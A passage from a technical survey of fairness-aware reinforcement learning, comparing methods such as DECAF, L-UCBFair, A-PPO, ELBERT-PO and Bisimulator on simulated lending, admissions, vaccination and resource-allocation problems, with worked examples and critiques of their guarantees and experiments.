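A learner that remembers what people received in the past must still choose between them now. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *DECAF*, leave that choice to a central allocator. A DQN estimates the value of each possible action for each person separately. The allocator then solves an optimisation problem to find the combination of actions with the highest total value that the available resources allow. This replaces the usual step of picking the best action for each person in isolation.

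In one version, separate networks estimate an action's usefulness U and its effect on fairness F. The allocator combines them as

Q = (1 − β)U + βF

where β is the weight on fairness. Suppose there is one item, and giving it to Alice has U = 5 and F = −2, while giving it to Bob has U = 4 and F = 1. Alice gets it if β is below 0.25, and Bob gets it if β is higher. The decision-maker can change β after training without starting again.

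Kumar and Yeoh measure fairness by the variance of people's accumulated benefits, so their method reduces inequality between individuals. Reducing a gap between demographic groups would need a different measure. They proved that a higher β never makes the next allocation less fair, but only if the estimates are perfect and the learner ignores the future (discount factor γ = 0). In their experiments, this also held for other discount factors, and the method outperformed earlier ones on several allocation problems.

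### Making one decision for the whole population

Another way to handle the dependence between people is to treat the whole population as the state. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023) define the state as the joint distribution of people's features, qualifications and groups. An action is a complete decision rule, such as a cut-off for each of two groups. The state and action together determine the disparity at that step, so Q-learning can treat the disparity like a reward.

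The price is a much larger problem, because both the population and the cut-offs can vary continuously. Yin and colleagues' algorithm, L-UCBFair, learns during deployment and needs no simulator. It works in episodes of H steps and keeps two action values, Q_r for reward and Q_g for fairness, where fairness at each step is 1 minus the disparity. It combines them as

Q_r + νQ_g

where ν is the current price of unfairness. In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

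1. It fits both values to the data so far and adds a bonus to actions that it knows little about.
2. It divides the possible actions into regions and chooses regions with higher combined values more often.
3. After the episode, it raises ν if the estimated total fairness is below the required level c, and otherwise lowers it or leaves it at zero.

With H = 150, for example, setting c = 142.5 allows an average disparity of 0.05 per step. The algorithm chooses between regions at random, so it can also mix actions, which ordinary Q-learning can't do.

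Yin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, both the regret and the total shortfall in fairness grow no faster than about H²√(d³K), where K is the number of episodes and d is the number of features that describe each state and action. Quadrupling the number of episodes roughly doubles this limit, so the limit on the average shortfall per episode falls by about half. Unlike the method of Satija and colleagues, L-UCBFair allows violations while it learns.

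This guarantee concerns how regret grows and means little over short periods. Regret can never exceed HK, because the reward per step is at most 1. With H = 150 and ten features, and ignoring constants, the proven bound falls below HK only after about 22.5 million episodes. In the simulations, loss and disparity fell within 2,000 iterations.

The most important assumption is linearity, meaning that the transitions, rewards and disparities must all be weighted sums of the same d features. Real populations are unlikely to behave this simply. For their experiments, Yin and colleagues first trained a neural network to find features that roughly met this condition. This training requires data about how the population behaves.

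The guarantee also relies on episodes. In the simulations, each episode started with a new, randomly chosen population, which a real lender can't arrange. The theorem allows any starting population, so a lender could begin each episode where the last one ended. But regret would then be measured only against the best policy from that point on, and wouldn't include any lasting damage from earlier episodes.

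Yin and colleagues also tested a deep method without a guarantee. TD3, short for twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient, learns action values together with a policy and can handle continuous actions. Their version, R-TD3, minimises

(1 − t/H) × loss + (t/H) × disparity

at each step t. In an episode of 150 steps, disparity has a weight of 10% at step 15 and 90% at step 135. This gives the policy time to change the population before fairness becomes the main goal, but it also tolerates more unfairness towards people who apply early.

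In simulations based partly on American census data, policies that optimised only the current step led to unequal qualification rates, even when their objective included demographic parity. The two reinforcement-learning methods, L-UCBFair and R-TD3, led to high qualification rates in both groups and a lower average loss. They could also pursue equal qualification rates directly, which a one-step policy can't do because its decisions affect only later rates. When the methods pursued equal rates in a fully synthetic population, R-TD3 had a lower loss than L-UCBFair, although R-TD3 has no guarantee.

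The reward in these comparisons counted only correct acceptances, so accepting an unqualified person brought no immediate penalty. In the synthetic population, accepting many people also lowered later qualification rates. A lender that loses money on every default would already have a reason to be stricter, so in practice planning ahead might improve less on a short-sighted policy.

### Correcting the data before learning

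Recent work also enforces fairness before Q-learning starts. In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) aim for counterfactual fairness, where a person would have the same chance of each decision if they had belonged to another group, with the same earlier decisions and the same unobserved personal factors.

The motivating case is PowerED, a 12-week programme to reduce opioid misuse. Each week, a learning algorithm chose among a short automated call, a longer automated call and a call from a counsellor, using information such as the patient's pain score. Such an algorithm could treat patients unfairly even if ethnicity is left out of the data. An earlier study found that Hispanic American patients often report fewer pain conditions, so an algorithm could underestimate their pain and give them fewer calls from counsellors.

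The method replaces each person's score with the scores that person would be expected to have in every group. Suppose a woman's pain score of 6 is higher than 80% of women's scores, and the corresponding score for men is 7. Her state becomes the pair (6, 7), and so does the state of a man who scores 7. Because their states are the same, the policy treats them alike. In later weeks, the comparison also accounts for earlier decisions and scores, including the estimated scores. The method adjusts rewards in a similar way and then applies fitted Q iteration, a form of Q-learning that uses stored records instead of new trials.

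Zhang, Zeng and colleagues proved upper bounds on the unfairness at each step and on the loss of return. The key assumption is that each score rises steadily with a single unobserved factor, so a person would keep the same rank in another group. Researchers cannot check this directly because they never observe the same patient in two groups.

The method also treats every effect of group membership as something to remove. Removing the effect corrects the error if women report less pain than they feel, but if the men in the example really are in more pain, the method gives them no more help than women who need it less.

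## Adapting PPO to reduce disparity

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, adjusts the probability of each action directly, unlike Q-learning. A neural network takes in the state, such as an applicant's credit score and group, and outputs the probability of each action. Fairness researchers have mainly added measures of disparity to PPO in four places: the reward, a separate constraint, the advantage and the environment that the learner sees.

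### How PPO changes a policy

A bank that uses PPO makes a batch of decisions with its current policy and then updates the policy from the results. Valdrighi and colleagues, for example, used batches of 2,048 decisions and went through each batch ten times. A second network estimates the value of each state, and the bank estimates an action's advantage by comparing what followed the action with that value. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

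These estimates describe the old policy, so they become unreliable if the policy changes a lot. PPO therefore limits how far one batch can move it. Let

ratio = new probability of the action / old probability of the action

For each decision in the batch, PPO calculates

min[ratio × A, clip(ratio) × A]

where A is the estimated advantage. With the common setting of 0.2, clip(ratio) replaces any value below 0.8 with 0.8 and any value above 1.2 with 1.2. PPO then adjusts the network to raise the average result.

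Suppose the bank had a 50% chance of approving an applicant, and the advantage of approval is 10. Raising the chance to 60% lifts the result from 10 to 12. Raising it to 70% makes the ratio 1.4, but the result stays at 12, so going past 60% gains nothing. If the advantage is −10, lowering the chance to 40% improves the result from −10 to −8, and lowering it further makes no difference. Clipping doesn't limit the penalty for changes in the wrong direction. If the chance of approval had instead risen to 70% with the same negative advantage, the result would be −14, and PPO would still push the chance down.

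### Penalising disparity in the reward

The simplest way to include fairness is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever disparity is above the tolerance ω:

new reward = reward − ζ × max(0, Δ − ω)

Yu and colleagues call this version R-PPO. With ζ = 2 and ω = 0.05, a disparity of 0.20 reduces the reward at that step by 0.30. Because the penalty is part of the return, PPO can learn to avoid decisions that would increase disparity many steps later.

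Yu and colleagues object that someone has to choose ζ, and that this choice sets a trade-off between profit and fairness that may be hard to justify. They also warn that a learner could exploit the penalty, for instance by collecting small, safe rewards without achieving the overall goal. In their own experiments, they set ζ to 10 for attention allocation, 2 for lending and 0.1 for vaccination, so the right value depends on the problem.

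The network's input is also a problem. Xu and colleagues point out that these studies calculate Δ from all the decisions so far. But the lending policy of Yu and colleagues receives only the current applicant's score and group, so the same input can carry different penalties. Adding a memory to the state, as Alamdari and colleagues did, would avoid this.

Researchers can also add the penalty to PPO's objective function instead of to the reward. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a game where two teams compete to grow berries of different colours. Half of each team can move only every second turn, and the aim is for slow and fast players to earn similar rewards. The penalty combines the difference between slow and fast players' rewards so far with the difference between the future rewards that the value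 networks predict for them.

The penalty reduced the disparity between slow and fast players by up to 50–60%, but under the fairest policy, slow players lost 53% of their rewards and fast players lost 56%. La Malfa and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1 for each part of the penalty and found no clear pattern.

The formula suggests one possible reason. The backward-looking part is calculated from finished games, so changing the network doesn't change it, and it should give PPO no gradient to follow. Yet one policy trained with only that part was among the fairest on another measure. Either the code applies the penalty differently from the formula, or training runs vary a lot by chance.

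### Setting a limit

A constrained MDP keeps fairness separate from profit. The algorithm maximises the return from the reward while keeping the return from a cost, here disparity, below a limit. The decision-maker chooses this limit and doesn't have to specify how much profit would offset a given amount of disparity.

Lagrangian PPO adjusts a penalty weight automatically, raising it while the policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy is within the limit. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), from 2017, looks for the best policy that meets the limit within a small region around the current one. FOCOPS, from 2020, first works out an ideal policy that meets the limit and then finds a policy close to it that the network can represent. Valdrighi and colleagues describe FOCOPS as also using a weight that grows while the policy breaks the limit.

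Yu and colleagues point out that methods for constrained MDPs are guaranteed to meet the limit only on average and after unlimited training, so a policy trained for a realistic time may still break it. These methods also require the constrained quantity to be a sum over time, which rules out the long-term benefit rate of Xu and colleagues.

CPO was applied early on to recommender systems. According to Yu and colleagues, *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* (Ge and colleagues, 2021) used a modified version to keep exposure fair over time between groups of recommended items, such as products, rather than groups of people.

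### Adding disparity to the advantage

Yu and colleagues' own method leaves the reward alone and changes the advantage. They call the algorithm POCAR and the resulting learner A-PPO. If a decision a moves the system from state s to state s′, the new advantage is

β₀ × A(s, a) + β₁ × min(0, ω − Δ(s)) + β₂ × min(0, Δ(s) − Δ(s′))

The last term applies only when Δ(s) is above ω. The two added terms work as follows:

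- The threshold term, with weight β₁, lowers the advantage whenever disparity is already above the tolerance.
- The change term, with weight β₂, lowers it further if disparity rises after the decision. Yu and colleagues describe this as a penalty for disparity that fails to fall, but under the formula the penalty is zero if disparity stays level.

The idea comes from Lyapunov stability, a theory engineers use to keep a system near a target. They define a quantity that measures how far the system is from the target and make sure it keeps falling. The adapted PPO uses disparity as that quantity.

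The table shows a worked example for a hypothetical loan application. Disparity is 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05, and the weights are β₀ = 1 and β₁ = β₂ = 0.5.

| | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Original advantage | −0.004 | +0.004 |
| Disparity after the decision | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Threshold term × 0.5 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Change term × 0.5 | 0 | −0.015 |
| New advantage | −0.079 | −0.086 |

The bank originally had a slight preference for refusing. Approval now has the higher advantage, so PPO will tend to make it more likely.

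### Which of the two terms does the work

The threshold term is by far the largest number in the table, but it is the same in both columns. Without it, the advantages would be −0.004 and −0.011, and approval's would still be higher by 0.007. The term never depends on the bank's decision, because disparity in state s is fixed before the bank decides.

PPO builds on the policy gradient, the average of the advantage multiplied by ∇log π(a | s). Here ∇ is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make the action more likely. Adding any number b(s) that depends only on the state contributes

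Σ π(a | s) × ∇log π(a | s) × b(s) = b(s) × Σ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all actions. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. For example, suppose the bank approves with probability 0.7, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of approval. A small increase in that parameter raises the log-probability of approval at a rate of 0.3 and lowers that of refusal at a rate of 0.7. On average, the two effects cancel: 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

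The same holds for PPO's objective without clipping. The threshold term can still affect training in three ways, but none of them favours the decision that reduces disparity. With clipping, the term can turn a positive advantage into a negative one, which changes which updates PPO clips. If a program normalises the combined advantages to a standard spread, a large threshold term shrinks the differences between actions. The term also makes updates noisier, because it cancels only on average.

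The change term depends on the decision through Δ(s′), so if A-PPO reduces disparity, this term is probably the reason. The tolerance still matters because it determines when the term applies.

Switching off one term at a time could test this, but Yu and colleagues don't report such an experiment. Xu and colleagues always set β₁ and β₂ equal in their comparisons, and Valdrighi and colleagues never tried setting either weight to zero when they tuned A-PPO.

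In their own algorithm, Valdrighi and colleagues keep the threshold term and drop the change term for simplicity. This is consistent with the argument because they define the disparity at step t to include the decisions made at step t, so approval and refusal can lead to different penalties. For qualification parity, however, a decision affects only later disparity, so they use the disparity at the next step instead.

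### How A-PPO performed

Yu and colleagues compared A-PPO with unconstrained PPO, R-PPO, CPO and several hand-designed rules. In the attention-allocation environment with five sites, A-PPO and R-PPO did about equally well. Both were more consistently fair than the greedy rule, although the greedy rule was the fairest by the end. With ten sites, A-PPO earned significantly more reward than R-PPO and was also fairer. CPO matched A-PPO's fairness there but took two to three times as long to train.

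CPO did badly with five sites because it soon drove incident rates to zero. The reward counts the incidents that the agency discovers, so an agency that prevents every incident earns nothing. In later tests, Xu and colleagues used a reward that counts only missed incidents.

In the lending environment, the bank that enforced equality of opportunity in every round was the fairest, but it had access to the true score distributions and repayment probabilities. Without this information, A-PPO came close in fairness and made more money. A-PPO's lead over R-PPO was smaller than in the ten-site problem. CPO was among the fairest but made no profit.

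A-PPO and R-PPO also earned more than unconstrained PPO in this test. That can't be a general benefit of fairness, because a bank that cares only about profit could always copy the fairer policy. Either unconstrained PPO hadn't found its best policy, or it gave too little weight to later profits. In a later test with tuned versions of each method, unconstrained PPO earned more than A-PPO.

A-PPO and R-PPO tied again in the vaccination environment. They were the fairest methods, and R-PPO earned only slightly more reward. CPO was also among the fairest, but it earned the lowest reward. Under unconstrained PPO, disparity rose steadily over the 20 steps.

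The evidence that changing the advantage works better than changing the reward therefore comes mainly from the ten-site problem. Even there, the reward score seems to include a disparity penalty, so it doesn't measure how many incidents the agency discovered. Perhaps A-PPO did better because it links disparity to the decision that has just changed it, whereas R-PPO has to learn that link from a noisy total over many steps.

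A-PPO also requires choosing weights. Yu and colleagues weighted the original advantage, the threshold term and the change term at 0.05, 0.32 and 0.63 for attention allocation, and at 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25 for vaccination. Like ζ, these weights set a trade-off between reward and fairness.

In later studies, A-PPO also had difficulty making a profit in one of Lear and Zhang's lending simulations, and Hu, Lear and Zhang warn that changing the advantage may not keep decisions fair at every step of training.

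### Looking beyond the next step

Xu and colleagues criticise A-PPO for comparing disparity only before and after one decision. If a health agency vaccinates someone who links two communities, it may widen the gap in vaccinations at first but prevent infections in the other community for weeks. A-PPO's change term penalises the immediate increase in disparity and ignores the later benefit.

Their method, ELBERT-PO, derives the change to the advantage from the long-term benefit rate, which adds up decisions before comparing groups. Group g's rate is B_g = S_g / D_g, where S_g and D_g are its discounted total supply and demand. With two groups, ELBERT-PO maximises

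return − α × (B₁ − B₂)²

where α is the weight on disparity. To use PPO, the bank needs to know how a change in the policy affects this objective. The quotient rule from calculus gives the effect on one group's rate:

∇B = ∇S / D − S × ∇D / D² = (∇S − B × ∇D) / D

One more unit of supply therefore raises the rate by about 1/D, and one more unit of demand lowers it by about B/D.

Supply and demand are themselves ordinary returns, so each has its own advantage, which standard PPO can estimate. Let A(S₁) be the advantage of an action for group 1's supply, and so on. The change that the action makes to group 1's benefit rate is then

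G₁ = [A(S₁) − B₁ × A(D₁)] / D₁

and G₂ has the same form. The derivative of the squared gap is 2(B₁ − B₂) times the change in the gap, so the fairness-aware advantage is

A_fair = A − 2α × (B₁ − B₂) × (G₁ − G₂)

PPO then runs as usual with A_fair in place of A.

For example, suppose group 1 has a supply of 80 and a demand of 100, while group 2 has 30 and 50. Their rates are 0.8 and 0.6. The bank considers a member of group 2, and approval would add 0.5 to the group's expected supply and 0.2 to its expected demand, compared with the policy's usual decision. Then

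G₂ = (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.0076

If the loan doesn't affect group 1 and α = 1,000, the correction for approval is 2 × 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.0076 = 3.04. The same effects on group 1's supply and demand would give G₁ = 0.0034 and a correction of −1.36. The correction is larger for group 2 mainly because its demand is smaller, so each loan changes its rate more.

The correction shrinks to zero as the gap closes, so ELBERT-PO can find compromises that a fixed bonus for each minority loan can't produce. In the earlier example with a low and a high state and γ = 0.3, the best policy under a squared penalty with α at about 0.29 approves 77% of people in the low state.

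ELBERT-PO also avoids R-PPO's hidden-history problem. It estimates how each decision affects future supply and demand, so it doesn't need to attach a penalty for past decisions to the current applicant.

### Fairness through changes in demand

A drawback of the formula for G is that higher demand lowers a group's rate for the same supply. In the lending environment, demand is the number of applicants who would repay. A loan that helps someone repay in future therefore raises demand, and the bank may then have to approve more people to keep the same rate. In the example, a loan that adds 0.5 to supply and 1 to demand would lower group 2's rate, even though it creates more qualified applicants.

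Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a reward for the disadvantaged group's demand. They didn't use this reward in their main experiments because they saw no dramatic fall in demand. In lending, the disadvantaged group's demand fell slightly while its supply rose a lot.

In attention allocation, demand is the number of incidents. ELBERT-PO reduced disparity largely by reducing incidents at the worst-off site and increasing them at the best-off site, which may have left residents of the best-off site worse off.

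### More than two groups

With several groups, training is unstable because only the groups with the highest and lowest benefit rates affect the disparity. If the two sites with the highest rates are at 0.90 and 0.89, the learner adjusts only the first until it falls below the second, and then switches.

Xu and colleagues therefore replace the maximum and minimum with smooth versions:

smooth disparity = (1/β) × log Σ exp(βB_g) + (1/β) × log Σ exp(−βB_g)

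A large β makes this approximation close to the true disparity, while a smaller β spreads the correction over more groups. For example, suppose β = 20 and two sites have rates of 0.90 and 0.89, with a third far below them. About 55% of the pressure to lower the highest rates then falls on the site at 0.90 and about 45% on the site at 0.89.

Xu and colleagues proved that the smooth version is never below the true disparity and exceeds it by at most 2 log(M) / β for M groups. With five sites and β = 20, this bound is 0.16, and the smooth disparity reaches it when all five rates are equal. The smooth version is therefore useful for training but not for reporting how fair a policy is. In their tests, β = 1 left a relatively large disparity, while β = 20 and β = 100 led to the same final level.

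### How ELBERT-PO performed

In the lending environment, ELBERT-PO reached a disparity of 0.02, more than 75% lower than that of either R-PPO or A-PPO. It was also 87.5% lower than unconstrained PPO's disparity, which implies that PPO's was about 0.16. ELBERT-PO also kept the bank's reward high.

Xu and colleagues first tried the original versions of the vaccination and five-site attention problems, but the methods' results hardly differed. In the attention problem, even unconstrained PPO had a disparity of only about 0.05, so the researchers made both problems harder. In the new vaccination problem, immunity has a 20% chance of wearing off at each step. In the new attention problem, incident rates grow much faster without attention than they fall with it, and the sites with the most incidents respond most slowly.

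In the harder vaccination problem, ELBERT-PO and R-PPO both reduced disparity to 0.01, but ELBERT-PO matched the reward of unconstrained PPO, while R-PPO's reward was much lower. A-PPO's disparity remained relatively large, which fits the criticism that it looks only one step ahead. In the harder attention problem, ELBERT-PO had the lowest disparity and the highest reward.

These results favour ELBERT-PO, but they come from problems that its developers redesigned after the original versions produced ties. The tests also measure disparity as a gap in benefit rates, which ELBERT-PO is trained to reduce. A-PPO's disadvantage could be smaller under another measure.

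ELBERT-PO needs careful tuning as well. Xu and colleagues set α to 10 in the original vaccination problem and 200,000 in lending. The right value depends on the size of the rewards and how each problem counts supply and demand, so tuning α for one problem gives little guidance for the next. In most of their tests, a larger α reduced disparity but slowed learning, and disparity could rise again if α was too large.

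### Changing what the learner sees

The fourth approach, Bisimulator, leaves PPO as it is and changes the rewards and observations it learns from. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues developed it in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*. They compare it to regulation, where a government changes banks' incentives and leaves the banks to maximise profit.

Bisimulation is a way of saying that two states behave alike. Under a given policy, two states are bisimilar if they produce the same expected reward and lead to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. A bisimulation metric measures how far they are from this. For a state s in group 1 and a state u in group 2, the distance is

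d(s, u) = difference in expected reward + γ × distance between the next states

The second part compares the probabilities of all possible next states, using the 1-Wasserstein distance with d itself as the measure of how far apart two states are. For example, suppose people in s earn the bank 1 at every step, people in u earn it 0.8, nobody changes state, and γ = 0.9. The distance between s and u must then satisfy d = 0.2 + 0.9 × d, so d = 2. The discounted returns are 10 and 8, which also differ by 2.

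Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues proved that the difference in returns cannot exceed this distance. So if training makes matching states in the two groups behave alike, the groups' returns must become similar too. The groups may have few scores in common, so the method matches people by rank. For instance, it compares the lowest-scoring quarter of one group with the lowest-scoring quarter of the other.

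Bisimulator can reduce the distance in two ways:

- **Rewards.** It adds a learned correction to the reward, which can differ between groups. In lending, this works like a subsidy or tax on loans to each group.
- **Observations.** It changes how far a credit score appears to rise after repayment or fall after a default. The learner sees the altered scores, while each borrower's true score and chance of repaying follow the original rules.

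Ordinary PPO then learns from the altered problem. In the lending test, Bisimulator learned to raise disadvantaged borrowers' visible scores more after a repayment and lower them less after a default. A bank using this version would have to maintain two sets of scores.

The proof doesn't fully establish that the resulting policy is fair, because the algorithm measures the distance using the corrected rewards. If loans to group 1 earn 1 and loans to group 2 earn 0.6, a correction of 0.4 makes them look equal, but the original rewards still differ. The correction may encourage the bank to lend more to group 2, but this has to be tested in experiments. The theorem also concerns the bank's returns rather than the borrowers' benefits.

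### A simple solution to the lending test

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compared the methods on a version of the lending environment, using ten random seeds and tuning every method. The approval rates below count only applicants who would repay, and the credit-score gap is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions at the end.

| Method | Bank's return | Approval rate, group 1 | Approval rate, group 2 | Gap in credit scores |
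|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained PPO | 3,869 | 95% | 42% | 3.02 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 3,440 | 94% | 72% | 2.52 |
| A-PPO | 3,366 | 87% | 84% | 2.31 |
| ELBERT-PO | 3,636 | 100% | 98% | 2.28 |
| PPO with Bisimulator | 3,583 | 100% | 100% | 2.24 |
| PPO with Bisimulator, rewards only | 3,568 | 100% | 100% | 2.22 |

Bisimulator closed the gap in approval rates but reduced the bank's return by about 7%. ELBERT-PO was almost as fair and its return was slightly higher, though the difference is within the margin of error. A-PPO's results varied a lot between seeds, with a margin of ±433 on its return.

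In this environment, even people with the lowest score repay 30% of the time, and people with the highest score default 10% of the time. The bank can't tell in advance who will repay, so it can approve 100% of would-be repayers only by lending to almost everyone. Bisimulator therefore found the simplest fair policy, which requires no planning, and ELBERT-PO came very close to it.

The bank can afford to lend to everyone in this test because a default costs it no more than a repaid loan earns. If a default cost four times as much, the bank would lose money lending at most score levels. The test therefore shows that these methods can find a fair policy when lending to everyone is nearly as profitable as the alternatives, but not whether they can find a good compromise when lending to everyone is much less profitable.

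In the second test, college applicants can pay to raise their test scores, but one group has less money to spend. Unconstrained PPO admitted 100% of the applicants in the richer group who would succeed, but only 22% of those in the poorer group. Bisimulator admitted 100% of these applicants in both groups, and the college's return hardly changed. The average amount that poorer applicants paid to get in fell from 1.83 to 1.18. ELBERT-PO left a gap of 8 percentage points in admissions, compared with 14 for A-PPO.

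In both tests, changing only the rewards worked about as well as changing both the rewards and the observations. Bisimulator also gave similar results with a deep Q-network in place of PPO. By contrast, the advantage-based methods only work with algorithms that use advantages.

### What each method requires

Any of these methods can be impractical if the decision-maker lacks the data or a realistic simulator. The table compares their main requirements.

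| Method | What it must observe | What people must choose | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-PPO | Disparity at each step | Penalty weight; tolerance | Very little |
| CPO and FOCOPS | A cost at each step | Limit; settings that control the updates | Varies |
| A-PPO | Disparity before and after each decision | Tolerance; weights on the terms | Very little |
| ELBERT-PO | Each group's supply and demand at each step | Weight on disparity; β with several groups | Two more value networks per group |
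| Bisimulator | Group membership, states and rewards | Weight on the reward correction; what the method may alter | Small for rewards, large for observations |

Valdrighi and colleagues timed several of these methods over 500,000 training steps. In their lending environment, unconstrained PPO took 7.3 minutes, A-PPO 7.8, FOCOPS 10.7 and ELBERT-PO 13.7. In the school-admission environment, which has many more inputs, FOCOPS was slightly faster than PPO, while ELBERT-PO took 77% longer than PPO. Much of ELBERT-PO's extra time comes from its additional networks, since it estimates five values instead of one when there are two groups, and eleven when there are five.

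Tuning multiplies these times by the number of combinations of settings tried. Valdrighi and colleagues tried 12 for A-PPO, 12 for FOCOPS and seven for ELBERT-PO, so tuning ELBERT-PO in lending took about as long as tuning A-PPO.

Changing observations requires far more data than changing only rewards, because Bisimulator has to collect new decisions each time it tries a new rule for the visible scores. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues allowed 300 such trials between policy updates, which is feasible in a simulator but not with real applicants. The version that changes only rewards can reuse the decisions it already has.

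When the fairness criterion is equality of opportunity, A-PPO and ELBERT-PO also need information on whether refused applicants would have repaid. Without it, both methods did little to reduce disparity in the lending test of Valdrighi and colleagues.

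## Fairness at each step and the causes of a long-term gap

A bank that trains a policy to close a long-term gap may favour one group in the short term. Suppose group 1 has an average credit score of 600, group 2 has an average of 500, and each loan adds 20 points on average in either group. If the bank approves both groups at the same rate, both averages rise and the gap stays at 100 points. If it approves 30% of group 1 and 80% of group 2, the gap narrows by 10 points a year and closes after ten years. Until then, a person's chance of getting a loan depends heavily on their group.

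Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024) explain the cause of this conflict in *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*. Group membership affects later scores partly through the bank's decisions and partly in ways that bypass them, as when a low score this year leads to a low score next year whatever the bank does. A new policy can change only the effect that passes through decisions. To close the gap, the bank's decisions have to offset the remaining effect by helping the group that is behind more than they help the other.

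### Whether to accept inequality now

The main reason to limit disparity at every step, as well as in the long run, is that later equality doesn't compensate the people whom the bank refuses along the way, who may never have benefited from their group's earlier lead. The law may also require limits at every step. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, cite the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids American lenders to let race, age or religion influence their decisions. Hu and colleagues point to the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against considering race in university admissions, and to critics who say that affirmative action discriminates against other groups and stigmatises the people it is meant to help.

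Equal treatment can also preserve an unequal starting point indefinitely. Lending strictly by credit score may never narrow the gap in scores between groups, even if it seems reasonable in any one year. Hu and Zhang argue for limiting unfairness both at each step and over the long term, because a limit at each step does not correct past discrimination and a long-term limit alone does not address bias along the way.

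How hard it is to combine fairness at each step with long-term fairness depends on how fairness at each step is defined. Some researchers require demographic parity or equality of opportunity, while others forbid group membership from influencing the decision. When one group has lower credit scores, a bank usually has to set a lower cut-off for that group to approve both groups at equal rates, which means using group membership. A policy that is fair at each step under one paper's definition can therefore be unfair under another's.

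### Enforcing equal rates at every step

Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, train a policy to maximise return while satisfying demographic parity or equality of opportunity at each step. The policy uses an applicant's score and group but not their qualification, which is recorded only in the training data.

Learning takes place in episodes, each of which follows people from both groups through a fixed number of decisions. To update the policy, the decision-maker does the following:

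1. It estimates rewards and transitions for each group by counting what has happened so far.
2. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of decisions that it has seldom tried.
3. It looks for the most profitable policy that keeps the estimated disparity within a small allowance at every step and gives every applicant some minimum chance of approval.

The allowance and the minimum chance both shrink as data accumulate. The minimum chance in episode k is k^(−1/3), which is 10% in episode 1,000 and 1% in episode 1,000,000.

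The third step uses occupancy measures, as Wen and colleagues do, but the problem is no longer linear. The policy can't use qualification, so it has to approve qualified and unqualified people with the same score at the same rate, and this condition multiplies unknowns together. Such problems can be very hard to solve exactly, so Deng and colleagues solve relaxed versions.

After an initial period, the proved upper limits on lost reward and on disparity both shrink roughly in proportion to k^(−1/3), where k is the number of episodes. Halving them therefore takes about eight times as many episodes, and early policies may be unfair. The proof also relies on the assumption that any state can follow any other in a single step, whatever the decision. This assumption fails in lending simulations where scores move one class at a time.

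Deng and colleagues tested the method on simulated borrowers, using credit scores of white and Black Americans. The simulation had five score levels and eight decisions per episode. They trained for up to 262,144 episodes and repeated each experiment five times. At a given return, their method produced less disparity than one that subtracted a penalty from the reward, and its results varied less.

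The reward in this test gave the bank an unusually strong reason to discriminate. For one group, a default cost nine times what a repaid loan earned, and for the other group the ratio was reversed. The bank therefore broke even at a 90% chance of repayment in one group and 10% in the other. This makes it a demanding test of the constraint, but it gives little idea of how the constraint would affect an ordinary lender.

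Stepwise constraints also don't address the difference between the bank's reward and the borrowers' well-being. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent the harm Liu and colleagues described, because that harm arises from this difference.

### Correcting decisions while training for the long term

In *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Lear and Zhang use separate methods for short-term and long-term fairness. They correct individual decisions to keep each step fair, and they modify the advantage function in PPO to bring the groups' circumstances closer together.

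The correction, called "action massaging", happens after the policy has chosen an action. The bank checks whether a different action would reduce the recent gap in approval rates among people who would repay. If it would, the bank switches to it, provided the policy gave the two actions probabilities that differ by less than a set threshold. Suppose the policy gives approval a 45% chance and refusal 55%, and it picks refusal. If approval would narrow the gap and the threshold is 20 percentage points, the bank approves the loan. PPO then learns from the approval as if the policy had chosen it.

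The threshold should protect the bank's profit by limiting switches to doubtful cases, but in the lending test it starts at zero and rises during training. Under the published formula, it reaches about 71 percentage points by iteration 100 and 99 by iteration 350, so by then the bank can overturn almost any decision. The correction also depends on the applicant's group, so it would break a rule that forbids group membership from influencing decisions.

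For the long-term goal, the method adjusts the advantage according to the distance between the groups' distributions of scores:

- If the per-step disparity is at most 0.05, a decision that reduces the distance gets a bonus equal to the reduction.
- If the per-step disparity is above 0.05, a decision that increases the distance gets a penalty equal to the increase.
- Otherwise, the advantage stays the same.

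The method therefore doesn't reward progress towards long-term equality while current decisions are too unequal.

Hu, Lear and Zhang tested it in three simulations:

**Loans.** The full method, Yu and colleagues' A-PPO, and a bank that enforced equality of opportunity at every step all kept per-step disparity below 0.1. The full method had the smallest distance between the groups' credit scores, and that distance kept falling. The bank earned about the same under every method.

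In attention allocation, fairness at each step means sending equal numbers of units to every site, and long-term fairness means equal incident rates. These goals conflict because a site with more incidents needs more units. A-PPO divided the units most equally but was among the worst methods for both long-term fairness and reward. The full method had the most equal incident rates, relatively low disparity at each step and a high reward.

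In the vaccination task, the full method did best on long-term fairness, which here means equal health in the two communities. A-PPO was the fairest at each step but earned the lowest reward. Vaccinating whoever had the most infected neighbours earned the highest reward and was the least fair.

Training for long-term fairness without correcting individual decisions didn't reliably keep each step fair in any of the three simulations. In attention allocation and vaccination, the full method still had more per-step disparity than A-PPO, so it was a compromise between long-term and per-step fairness.

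### Equal gains and equal treatment at equal benefit

Lear and Zhang try to equalise the groups' expected gains in qualification by adding a penalty to PPO that grows with the square of the difference between those gains.

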